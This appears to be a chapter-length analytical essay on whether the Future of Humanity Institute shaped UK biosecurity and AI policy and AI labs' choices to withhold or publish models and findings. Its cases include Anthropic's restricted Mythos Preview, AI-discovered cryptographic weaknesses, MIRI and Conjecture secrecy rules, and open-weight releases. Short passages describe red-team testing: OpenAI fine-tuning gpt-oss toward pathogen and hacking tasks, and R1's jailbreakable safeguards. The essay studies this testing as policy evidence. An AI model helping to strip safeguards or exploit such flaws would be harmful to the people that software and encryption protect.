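The pandemic explains most of the changes to risk management and biosecurity better than FHI does. When the Lords debated the committee's report in January 2023, its chair recalled that officials had expected a coronavirus pandemic to cause up to 100 deaths. The actual number by then was 211,000 (House of Lords, 2023). The government's request for evidence on its new *Biological Security Strategy* (UK Government, 2022) also begins with the lessons of Covid-19. FHI's researchers had recommended a leadership council in 2019, but the government announced one only after the pandemic. The researchers seem to have influenced what the government did once it had decided to act.

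Officials had also worked on national risk for years before this. In its first Biological Security Strategy, published in 2018, the government had already promised a central contact for dual-use research, so FHI's witnesses were partly asking it to keep its own promises. Later policy also responded to other dangers. In its report on the first year of its Resilience Action Plan, the UK Government (2026) cited hostile acts by Russia, cyber attacks and severe weather as well as new technology.

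In 2021, *Future Proof* costed three of its five AI policies at a total of £2.3 million a year. The taskforce received £100 million in 2023. The same people had been making much the same arguments throughout, so the increase must have had other causes. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, and by the following spring ministers could try the technology themselves. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead in a field where it had strong universities and DeepMind.

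The labs also had direct access to the government. On 24 May 2023 Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the government mentioned existential threats from AI in its account of the meeting. Companies that kept their models private could gain from rules based on the view that open release was dangerous, and all the labs had an interest in voluntary standards.

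The government's 2021 AI strategy mentioned non-aligned AGI more than a year before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT can't explain the reference. It is probably the clearest sign in British policy that researchers at FHI and similar institutes had changed what the government thought about AI. Even there, the influence was limited to which dangers officials took seriously. The only traces of FHI's ideas about publication are one use of "information hazards" in evidence and one unadopted rule that resembles a remedy for the unilateralist's curse. There is somewhat more evidence of differential technological development, since the government paid for disease detection and AI safety research, but the pandemic was reason enough to fund disease detection.

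### Complaints about a small network

In September 2023 *Politico* published an investigation by Laurie Clarke titled "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans". It reported that people and organizations working with the taskforce had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has made AI risk one of its main causes. Some had received money from Open Philanthropy, which also funded FHI and GovAI. Critics told Clarke that worry about distant catastrophes was drawing attention away from present harms such as biased software.

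Just before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals made a related complaint in an open letter to Sunak. They called the summit a missed opportunity and said a few large companies had too much influence over it, while the workers and communities most affected by AI had almost none.

Some scholars within the field had already raised a deeper objection. *Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer, who had worked at FHI, and Luke Kemp of the Cambridge centre, first appeared in 2021. It argues that research on existential risk mixes moral assumptions with its analysis, and that these assumptions affect which risks researchers put first and which policies they recommend. It also warns that such research could increase other catastrophic risks. For instance, a government that fears losing control of AI might build powerful systems in secret to get them first.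 The paper proposes a more democratic approach.

Defenders of the government's approach could point out that shared funding doesn't show that an argument is wrong, and that the concern extended well beyond this network. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected AI scientists, both warned publicly in 2023 that AI might threaten humanity, and neither needed Open Philanthropy's funding to get public attention. The taskforce also recruited Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in bias and other social harms.

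These replies answer the charge that a few donors invented the concern, but do less to address the complaint about access. Ord and his colleagues could offer ministers costed proposals, expert witnesses and people ready to take government jobs, partly because donors had supported this work for years. Few groups concerned with workers' rights or biased software had comparable resources. The network's advantage was greatest in 2023, when the government had to set up a new body within months and very few people outside the labs had spent years studying how to govern advanced AI.

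## Restricted models and withheld findings in 2026

On 7 April 2026, almost two years after FHI closed, Anthropic announced that it had built a model it would not offer to the public. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet and would not publish their methods. The December decision restricted access to information rather than to a tool.

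### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model whose programming skill also made it very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance.

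Anthropic gave two main reasons for withholding the model. It expected other developers to reach similar capabilities soon, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely", and wanted defenders to repair important software before that happened. It also lacked filters good enough to block the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to test new ones on a less capable model first.

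Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with eleven partners: Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, JPMorganChase, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source security. Once the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

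The announcement described three examples of flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had survived for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, although an automated tool had tested the faulty line five million times. The third was a set of flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers. For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, so that it could later prove what it had known, and promised the details once a fix was in place.

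Fixing the flaws may take much longer than finding them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, was already spending hours a day on AI-generated reports of flaws, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Anthropic thought defending the world's software might take years.

### Wider access and OpenAI's Astra

Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but eventually wanted customers to be able to use models like it safely. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security teams apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, including the newer Mythos 5.1. Approved teams face fewer of the filters that block risky requests. The change made Mythos a fairly ordinary case of structured access, in which Anthropic restricted particular uses more than the model itself.

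On 1 September, OpenAI similarly announced limits on its Astra model, which it said had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI would soon release Astra broadly, but at first only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's example, or both companies may have reached the same answer because they had the same problem.

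By then many others were also warning that time was short. In June, a group of intelligence agencies warned of AI-powered attacks, saying "The timeline is not years, it is months" (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter about what Otto (2026) calls a narrow "defenders' window" in *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*.

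The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated that open models were generally four to eight months behind. If the same gap applied to security skills, a model comparable to Mythos Preview could have first become available for anyone to download between August and December 2026. Glasswing's partners therefore had a useful but short head start, and a hospital or small software company that first got access in October may have had almost none.

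### Where the defenders-first design came from

Anthropic handled individual flaws through coordinated disclosure, the usual practice in computer security. It also named the organizations preparing the defence and planned to develop recommendations with them on disclosure, software updates and patching. One would expect all of this from people trained in security.

Coordinated disclosure does less to explain why Anthropic withheld the model. It applies to a particular flaw, which stops being dangerous once everyone has installed the patch, but a model can keep finding new flaws. Security researchers have often released their tools to everyone. For example, Metasploit, a collection of software for testing whether known attacks work, has been free to download since 2003. Anthropic also paid for defenders to use the model rather than only waiting.

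A closer match is "differential access", which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposed in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025). Shaun Ee and his co-authors described three approaches for AI with cyber capabilities. A developer would promote access to the least risky capabilities, manage access to riskier ones, and deny access to the most dangerous ones by default. Even then, it would give defenders priority so that they could prepare for attackers to gain similar capabilities. Project Glasswing looks like the strictest approach and the October programme like the middle one.

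Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who sits on GovAI's board, made a related argument in 2025. She thought efforts to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would eventually fail, and that society should instead use the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. Anthropic's case for acting quickly has the same structure.

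Both proposals resemble differential technological development. But Anthropic's announcement doesn't cite either proposal, Bostrom, or anyone else at FHI. Even if Ee and his colleagues got their idea from Bostrom, there would still be no evidence that Anthropic got it from them. On its separate *Project Glasswing* page, Anthropic describes the aim as giving defenders "a head start", which it could have chosen without drawing on any theory.

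The idea was nevertheless familiar inside Anthropic, which had written in 2023 about wanting to "differentially accelerate" safety work. Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, had helped write the Malicious Use report and manage GPT-2's release. The day before the Glasswing announcement, he wrote in his newsletter that AI good at finding flaws for defensive purposes "can easily be repurposed for offensive purposes". FHI's ideas may have made it easier for Anthropic to think about the release in terms of who should get the model first. But a company that discovered its new model could break into most of the world's software would probably have contacted the makers of that software anyway.

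The unilateralist's curse had little bearing on the April decision, because few if any other labs could have released a comparable model. The danger grew as competitors caught up, and Anthropic could reduce it only by persuading them to hold back too. Anthropic invited other AI developers to help set standards, and Google was a partner from the start, but OpenAI was not. The developer Simon Willison, quoted in The Decoder, wanted OpenAI included because its GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding flaws. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Anthropic consulted OpenAI before deciding.

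### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

Banks, websites and messaging services rely on public-key cryptography, which uses mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. A large quantum computer could break the most common types, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, so governments and companies had begun moving to *post-quantum* standards, which use different problems.

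Anthropic was at first quite open about what its models could do in this field. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing documents. The other was an improved attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use.

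Many cryptographers welcomed this sort of work. Willison (2026) quotes one of them, Matthew Green, who thought there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", the study of how to break codes. The world was choosing new standards, and it was better to find a weak one before everybody depended on it. On 30 November, Anthropic published further results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind several post-quantum methods. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, explains that the new attack would need a quantum computer of astronomical size to threaten today's systems.

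Two days later the NSA told operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. Its advisory, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), said AI companies had informed the government of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". These discoveries were separate from the lattice results. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that officials saw no immediate threat.

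Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also changing their models to stop them from helping anyone develop new attacks on common cryptography. Both companies planned to move their own systems to post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their previous schedules.

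In July and November, Anthropic published attacks on methods that few people used yet, so designers could repair or avoid them. It withheld weaknesses in systems that people already depended on. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework would support this distinction. The post-quantum standards are unaffected and provide a defence, but installing them everywhere will take years, and they can't protect messages already intercepted. The NSA warned that adversaries were collecting encrypted information to read later.

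The warning carried some risk because it told other researchers that a search for the weakness was likely to succeed, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. But few organizations would have hurried to replace their encryption without being told why. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, and told people to "assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve" was affected. His comment gave attackers a general idea of where to look, but defenders needed it to know what to replace. The labs and the NSA appear to have made this trade-off without using FHI's terms.

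### The NSA's request for a pause

The labs' private talks with the government had begun in the summer. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had reported much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. They hadn't broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause. One fear was that China might steal the work.

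Accounts of the pause differ. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed people who say all three companies complied. One of them said that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October and that Google's research had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei thought it was unclear whether every lab had paused. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* (2026) says OpenAI reportedly banned its researchers from using its models to research breaking encryption, because a major breakthrough could "melt the internet". The joint statement of 5 December does not mention a pause.

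According to the Reuters report, the NSA was also considering much more lasting restrictions:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography.
- Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic methods.
- The NSA would see any significant code-breaking result first.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. The last resembles the voluntary 1981 scheme, in which cryptographers showed the agency their papers before publication, but a clearance requirement would go much further. Some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and be forbidden to read it.

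The procedure closely follows the older dispute between the NSA and academic cryptographers. The labs consulted an intelligence agency in private, gave the public few details and did not set a date for publishing the rest, which security researchers usually do. Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

### Goldwasser's objection

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the 2012 Turing Award, supports careful disclosure. She thinks companies should coordinate with security agencies and other cryptographers when a discovery threatens systems in use, because people need time to understand it and respond. But she distinguishes this from slowing the research. Cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried and failed to break it, so less research means less reason for trust. She also doubts that anyone can confine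 mathematical discoveries to one country or a few AI labs. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as *Fortune* disclosed with her article, although her argument is common among cryptographers.

Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement, which suggests they accepted limits on publication more readily than limits on research. The security expert Christopher Soghoian was blunter about the NSA's plans, telling Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

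The best reply to Goldwasser is that research and disclosure are hard to separate if someone can steal the results. If a lab discovers how to break a common cipher, a foreign intelligence service would want the method even if the lab never published it. How much this matters depends on how good the lab's security is and how soon the thief would have made the discovery anyway. A pause protects people if labs are easy to rob and foreign researchers are years behind, but it mostly delays defenders if those researchers are only months behind. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and pointed to estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones.

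### How many others could find the same weaknesses

Two labs made their discoveries separately within a few months of each other, and a third was making progress on similar mathematics. It is unclear from the joint statement whether the two labs found the same weaknesses, but more than one company could find such weaknesses.

Suppose five other groups each have a 10% chance of making the same discovery in any given month. These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly a secret finding can be rediscovered. The chance that all five fail for six months is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. With only one other group, it would be 53%. Each group that succeeds can then decide for itself whether to publish, sell or exploit the result, or tell someone who can prepare a defence.

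This case resembles the unilateralist's curse more closely than the decision about Mythos Preview does. Several labs knew something dangerous, any of them could have published it, and the labs known to have had it held back. They also talked to each other and deferred to an institution, as Bostrom and his co-authors recommend. However, they reported to the government first, and it is unclear when they began talking to each other. Neither company has described becoming less confident in its own judgement because another lab disagreed, and a request from the NSA is enough to explain what they did.

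The NSA is also an unusual institution to defer to, because it breaks foreign codes and may benefit when a weakness stays secret and unrepaired. In this case it urged people to replace the affected systems, which is evidence that it put defence first. Its proposed rules could still create the reverse of the curse. Suppose publishing some future result would do good, and three labs and the agency each have a 0.84 chance of recognizing this. If all four must agree, they will publish it only about half the time. The rule would not bind foreign labs.

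### The charge of marketing

Willison wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", although he expected the caution was justified for Mythos Preview. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public during 2026, and Anthropic did so on 19 November, eleven days before it published the lattice results. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, an essay by the cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026), describes the scary headlines that followed, although the results concerned a new generation of methods, not the ones protecting people's money.

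Anthropic may also have given up less through its restraint than it seems. It planned to charge participants for Mythos Preview once their free use ran out, and several were large companies that it would have wanted as customers anyway. It also used the announcement to argue that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI, a policy that would benefit an American AI company.

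The evidence of danger was still far stronger than it had been for GPT-2 in 2019.

| Case | Main evidence of danger | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Samples of plausible false news | Anyone could read the samples, but nobody had shown that they would cause harm |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Flaws in important software, some of them already fixed | Maintainers could check the flaws reported to them, and outsiders the published ones |
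| Cryptography, December 2026 | Undisclosed mathematical weaknesses | Governments and briefed companies |

OpenAI had to guess whether people would use GPT-2 to deceive others on a large scale, whereas a flaw that lets a stranger crash a computer is dangerous regardless of what anyone thinks of the company that found it. In one of Anthropic's tests, its previous best model had produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Outside the company, the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman said that AI-generated reports of flaws had been mostly worthless until "the world switched" about a month earlier. His remark supports Anthropic's warning about AI in general, but it also suggests that other models were already useful for finding flaws, which makes withholding one model somewhat less valuable. The total of thousands of serious flaws was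 still Anthropic's own count.

Outsiders can't check the cryptographic weaknesses in the same way. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on Green's blog, explains that a complete attack is easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret key. A subtler improvement is much harder to verify, and even a computer-checked proof needs an expert to confirm that it proves the right thing. Outsiders can't do any of these checks while the labs keep their methods secret.

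But people with access to more information took the findings seriously. British cybersecurity officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery affecting cryptography in use, while agreeing that there was no immediate threat. Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, sped up their move to stronger encryption. Prince is a less neutral witness, since Cloudflare sells internet security, but the day before the NSA's advisory he told Nolan (2026), in *‘This isn’t over’*, that AI was on course to break some of the mathematics behind it.

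The pause is even harder to explain as publicity, because the companies kept it secret for weeks, lost research time to it and now face rules that could exclude many of their foreign employees from the work.

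## How labs with close and distant ties to the institute behaved

Anthropic and OpenAI both employed people who knew FHI's work long before 2026, so their restraint that year can't show whether those connections mattered. Comparing them with other organizations provides a rough test. If FHI's ideas changed what labs released, organizations close to the institute should have withheld more than others, done so earlier, and given reasons that resemble those ideas.

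### MIRI's closed research

A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) talked Connor Leahy out of releasing his copy of GPT-2. MIRI was one of the organizations closest to FHI. The two groups studied many of the same problems and shared some people. Stuart Armstrong, the FHI researcher who wrote the response to the unilateralist's curse, was also a MIRI research associate.

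In MIRI's *2018 Update*, executive director Nate Soares announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless somebody decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected safety benefit.

Soares called MIRI's work "deconfusion", meaning the search for concepts clear enough to state the problem of controlling advanced AI. He worried that the same concepts might help people build more powerful AI. His example of a finding that would be safe to spread was interval arithmetic, which tracks how large a computer's rounding errors could be and makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. His example of a riskier one was probability theory, which can't recognize a cat in a photograph but which the inventors of machine learning relied on. Since MIRI couldn't tell in advance which of the two a discovery would resemble, Soares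 favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

His other reasons had less to do with danger. MIRI was in a hurry, explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time, and few outsiders used them. Researchers also reported that they thought more freely in closed meetings, because they could develop each new idea without first asking whether it was safe to share.

MIRI's policy of keeping research private is one of the better cases for FHI's influence. When MIRI announced the policy, it named differential technological development as something to consider when choosing which findings to develop further. MIRI also had no product to protect. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, was writing about the dangers of AI before FHI existed, so MIRI might well have become secretive without FHI's influence.

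Secrecy normally makes it harder for a research charity to raise money, because donors want to see results. This was less of a problem for MIRI than for most. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest funder, which already shared many of MIRI's worries. That December, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the undisclosed project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Some of the staff left. Soares didn't know whether the fault lay in the theory, the execution or the difficulty of the subject. Outside critics might have helped him find out, but MIRI's nondisclosure policy had excluded most of them. Because of the policy, nobody outside MIRI can judge whether the withheld results were dangerous.

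MIRI kept most of its other research private at that point, but its priorities later changed almost completely. In 2018 it said its work was not outreach. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) listed "broad public communication and policy change" as its top priority, which it hoped would lead to an international agreement to halt frontier AI development for a very long time.

### Conjecture's rules for secrets

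Leahy co-founded Conjecture, a London company that studied AI safety, in March 2022. It raised about $10 million, mostly from commercial investors. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) followed in July and went further than anything the larger labs had published. It sorted projects into three levels:

- **Secret.** Only people on a written list may know about the project.
- **Private.** Named groups may know, such as Conjecture's staff or another safety organization.
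- **Public.** Anyone may know, although staff should still use discretion.

Any new project that might conceivably make AI more capable had to start as a secret. Anyone who deliberately leaked one, including a founder, would be dismissed. Leahy, as "infohazard coordinator", had access to every project.

Conjecture justified the lists by calculating how likely a group is to keep secrets. If each of 30 employees has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 74%. At 95% each, it falls to 21%, and at 90%, to 4%. The calculation has the same form as the one behind the unilateralist's curse, but Conjecture was worried about a careless or disloyal colleague rather than an optimistic one.

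The rule for publishing comes closer to the remedies that Bostrom and his co-authors proposed. A private project could become public only if every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed. The company was considering Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, among others, as outsiders. Such a rule protects against one overconfident researcher, but it also lets one overcautious member block a harmless result. If five members each independently have a 0.84 chance of recognizing a harmless result as harmless, all five will approve it only 42% of the time, and the outsiders might still refuse.

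Conjecture used "infohazard" more narrowly than Bostrom had. Its policy covered only information that could speed up the arrival of AGI, such as code that trains networks faster, or the fact that Conjecture was using a particular published technique, which would draw attention to it. Bostrom calls this second kind an attention hazard, but the policy named neither him nor FHI. Its list of considerations did mention functional decision theory, a theory from MIRI on which people should choose as though they were also choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. Conjecture summarized this as "Don't mess it up for everyone." FHI's vocabulary had evidently become common among people who worried about AI, and Conjecture could have picked it up from any of them.

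Conjecture said the policy was not for protecting its reputation, and it published the rules so that others could hold it to them. That counts in its favour, but any AI start-up would keep something like a faster way to train networks from its competitors, so a purely commercial company might have kept much the same secrets.

The policy didn't spread. Conjecture (2022) reported in November that many people had praised it, but no other organization had publicly committed to anything similar, and the company knew of only one that had done so privately. Anthropic has described a formal infohazard review for difficult cases but has not published comparable rules. Leahy, like MIRI, moved from secrecy to public advocacy, announcing in March 2026 that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

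### Google's unreleased models

Google announced LaMDA, a chatbot for open-ended conversation, in May 2021 but did not open it to the public. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that two of its developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pushed for a public demonstration and that executives refused, saying the program didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in 2021 and founded Character.AI.

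Google treated Imagen, which made pictures from written descriptions, similarly in May 2022. Its researchers published a paper but no code or public demonstration. They cited possible misuse and the training data, which included pornography, racist language and social stereotypes from the web. Solaiman classes Imagen as fully closed and notes that developers of such systems can choose flattering examples, such as pictures with animals but no people.

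FHI appears to have had little influence on these decisions. LaMDA and Imagen came from Google's research division, which was separate from DeepMind until 2023, and the stated concerns were bias, offensive content and falsehood. Those were the main subjects of AI ethics research, and Google had been in a public dispute about them since late 2020, when Timnit Gebru, a leader of its ethics team, lost her job after a conflict over a paper on language models.

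Google also risked damaging its search engine, which earned most of its money, if it released a chatbot that invented answers. Jeff Dean, its head of AI research, told staff in December 2022 that Google faced more "reputational risk" than a small start-up, according to CNBC. Geoffrey Hinton, who left the company in 2023, was kinder, telling *The New York Times* that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year.

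Both accounts fit what happened next. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google announced Bard, a public chatbot based on LaMDA, about ten weeks later. The models still produced false statements, but holding back had become a greater threat to Google's search business than releasing a flawed chatbot.

### GPT-4 and DeepMind's papers

OpenAI published a 98-page technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023 that omitted the model's size, design, training data and computing power. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" as competition, but that he expected this to change. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly in the past, though he had expected it to become less open ever since his email of January 2016.

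Another part of the same publication is better evidence that ideas like FHI's had an influence. OpenAI wrote that it feared a race in which labs would lower their safety standards, and that this was one reason it spent eight months on safety work before launching GPT-4. Expert forecasters it consulted thought that a further six-month delay and a quieter announcement would each slow the race. Bostrom had made a similar argument about racing in his paper on openness, and waiting gave OpenAI less time in the market. The fear of a race may therefore have affected when OpenAI released GPT-4, though competition seems to have determined most of what it left out of the report.

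DeepMind's record is harder to reconcile with the view that ties to FHI produce secrecy. Demis Hassabis had known people at the institute since at least 2011, but DeepMind published a great deal over the next decade, including the code for its protein model AlphaFold 2 in 2021. It did withhold Gopher, a large language model, that year. Its researchers listed "information hazards" among the harms of language models, but they meant private or sensitive facts that a model might reveal to a user, not the danger of publishing the research.

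By early 2023 Hassabis had told *TIME* that the industry's habit of publishing openly might have to end. Wasil and colleagues take this remark as a sign of interest in stricter policies. Hassabis spoke of the need for care with dangerous technology, but also complained about people who read others' research without contributing any.

Current and former researchers who talked to the *Financial Times* in 2025 about DeepMind's six-month publication delays said the company had added more layers of review and had become reluctant to publish anything that competitors could use or that made its Gemini models look bad. One said they couldn't imagine DeepMind now releasing the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models. DeepMind reportedly also stopped a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT, although a person close to the company said that it routinely published such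 work after giving the affected developer time to fix the problem, which is coordinated disclosure. None of these accounts suggests that researchers had to show a paper was safe for the world before they could publish it.

### Open release by people who knew the arguments

EleutherAI, the research collective that Leahy started with Sid Black and Leo Gao in 2020, published its weights, code and training data, although its founders had thought about the risks more than most people in AI. Leahy had withheld his GPT-2 replica a year earlier for the sake of the precedent. In June 2021 he argued that releasing a large language model would on balance help safety research, and that well-funded groups could already build their own. EleutherAI also said it would not release a model that was larger or better than any in existence.

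EleutherAI's members accepted that some models might be too dangerous to publish but denied that theirs were. Some of the promised research did happen. For instance, academics used the group's GPT-J model to find where a network stores particular facts and to change them. But Black later co-founded Conjecture with Leahy, and Gao commented on Conjecture's secrecy policy. The same few people had adopted nearly opposite practices within two years, so knowing the arguments clearly didn't determine what they would do.

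Meta began more cautiously. In February 2023 it offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted them on the forum 4chan. Solaiman had warned weeks earlier that screening is unreliable for models people can download. In June two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask why the company had taken such a risk. The same month Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, argued in a public debate in Toronto that AI did not threaten humanity's existence. In July Meta released Llama 2, whose weights most businesses could use for free.

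Meta's leaders had certainly heard the case against open release, though not necessarily in FHI's terms, and they rejected it. In a July 2024 essay, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", Zuckerberg argued that many people would examine an open model and find its faults, and that large institutions could use their greater computing power to hold off small groups of attackers. Like advocates of marginal risk, he compared the danger with what people could already find through a search engine. He thought closing models wouldn't keep them from China because spies would steal them. He also gave commercial reasons: Meta's business didn't rely on selling access to models, and it didn't want to depend on a competitor's system, as it had depended on Apple's phones.

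Meta has become less open since. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence group, without releasing the weights, though it said it hoped to open later versions. It had spent the previous year hiring researchers at very high salaries, which gave it another reason to withhold the weights.

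DeepSeek, a Chinese lab owned by the hedge fund founder Liang Wenfeng, published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Liang had told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage, and that publishing wins respect and attracts talented people. OpenAI's founders had held much the same view in 2015. When DeepSeek's researchers described R1 in *Nature* in September 2025, they acknowledged that people could trick it into giving dangerous instructions, that its reasoning made such plans more workable, and that further training could remove its safeguards. They therefore understood the main objection to publishing weights by then, though it is unclear whether they had considered it before releasing R1. DeepSeek continued to publish weights afterward. Other Chinese companies had their own reasons for openness. Alibaba, for example, publishes the Qwen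 models and rents out the computers on which customers run them.

DeepSeek's success put pressure on OpenAI. Eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. In July he postponed the company's planned open model to run more safety tests, explaining that once the weights were out, OpenAI couldn't pull them back. It released gpt-oss on 5 August.

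OpenAI's researchers tested the model unusually thoroughly by training it to cause harm, as an attacker might. For biology, they rewarded the larger model for solving problems relevant to making a pathogen, and let it search the web. For hacking, they trained it on security exercises that required breaking into systems. The altered model stayed below the level that OpenAI's own rules classed as high risk. Outside experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted some of their suggestions.

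OpenAI took the irreversibility of open weights seriously enough to delay releasing gpt-oss, but competition seems to explain why it wanted to publish an open model at all. OpenAI judged gpt-oss partly against existing open models, including DeepSeek's, so DeepSeek, which has no known connection to FHI, made it easier for OpenAI, which has many, to justify releasing a similar model.

### What the comparison can show

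| Case | Ties to FHI | Decision | Stated reason | Likely commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2018 | Close | Kept most research private | Speed, focus, fear of helping capabilities | Almost none |
| Conjecture, 2022 | Indirect, through people worried about AI | Secret by default if it might advance AI | Avoid bringing AGI closer | Protecting methods from competitors |
| OpenAI, GPT-4, 2023 | Close, through former staff | Withheld technical details | Competition and safety | Protecting its lead |
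| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Close, through Hassabis and Dafoe | Reportedly delayed strategic papers | Competition, according to insiders | Protecting Gemini |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss, 2025 | Close, through former staff | Published weights after tests | Broad access, little added risk | Answering open competitors |
| Google, LaMDA and Imagen, 2021–22 | Distant | Withheld models | Bias, misuse, quality | Protecting search and reputation |
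| EleutherAI, 2020–22 | Indirect, through people worried about AI | Published everything | Helping safety research | Little, though sponsors gained |
| Meta, Llama, 2023–24 | Distant | Published weights | Scrutiny, wide access | Avoiding dependence on competitors |
| DeepSeek, R1, 2025 | None known | Published weights | Respect, recruitment | Attention and talent |

The closer organizations appear to have withheld more, but the difference could be due to chance. If Conjecture counts as close and EleutherAI as distant, four of the five close cases involved holding something back, compared with one of the four distant cases. If the five restrictive decisions were distributed among the nine cases at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in six. Conjecture and EleutherAI also shared two founders, so it makes little sense to separate them. With both in the same group,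 whichever group it is, the chance rises to more than one in three.

Even these odds are too generous, because the cases are neither independent nor a random sample. OpenAI published gpt-oss partly in response to DeepSeek, and Conjecture grew out of EleutherAI. All nine cases were chosen because they are well known, so the table omits projects that labs quietly dropped and the hundreds of companies and universities that published as usual without considering these questions. The decisions also differ in kind, since delaying a paper by six months is a much smaller step than keeping a model private permanently.

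Commercial interest appears to fit better, since it can explain nearly every row except MIRI and perhaps EleutherAI. But some of that fit is weak evidence, because a commercial motive can be found in hindsight for either publishing or withholding a model. Wasil and colleagues point out that publishing helps labs attract investment and talented researchers, while Solaiman lists competition and intellectual property among the reasons for withholding parts of a model. The explanation would be more convincing if someone had predicted in 2022 that Meta would publish its best models and later stop.

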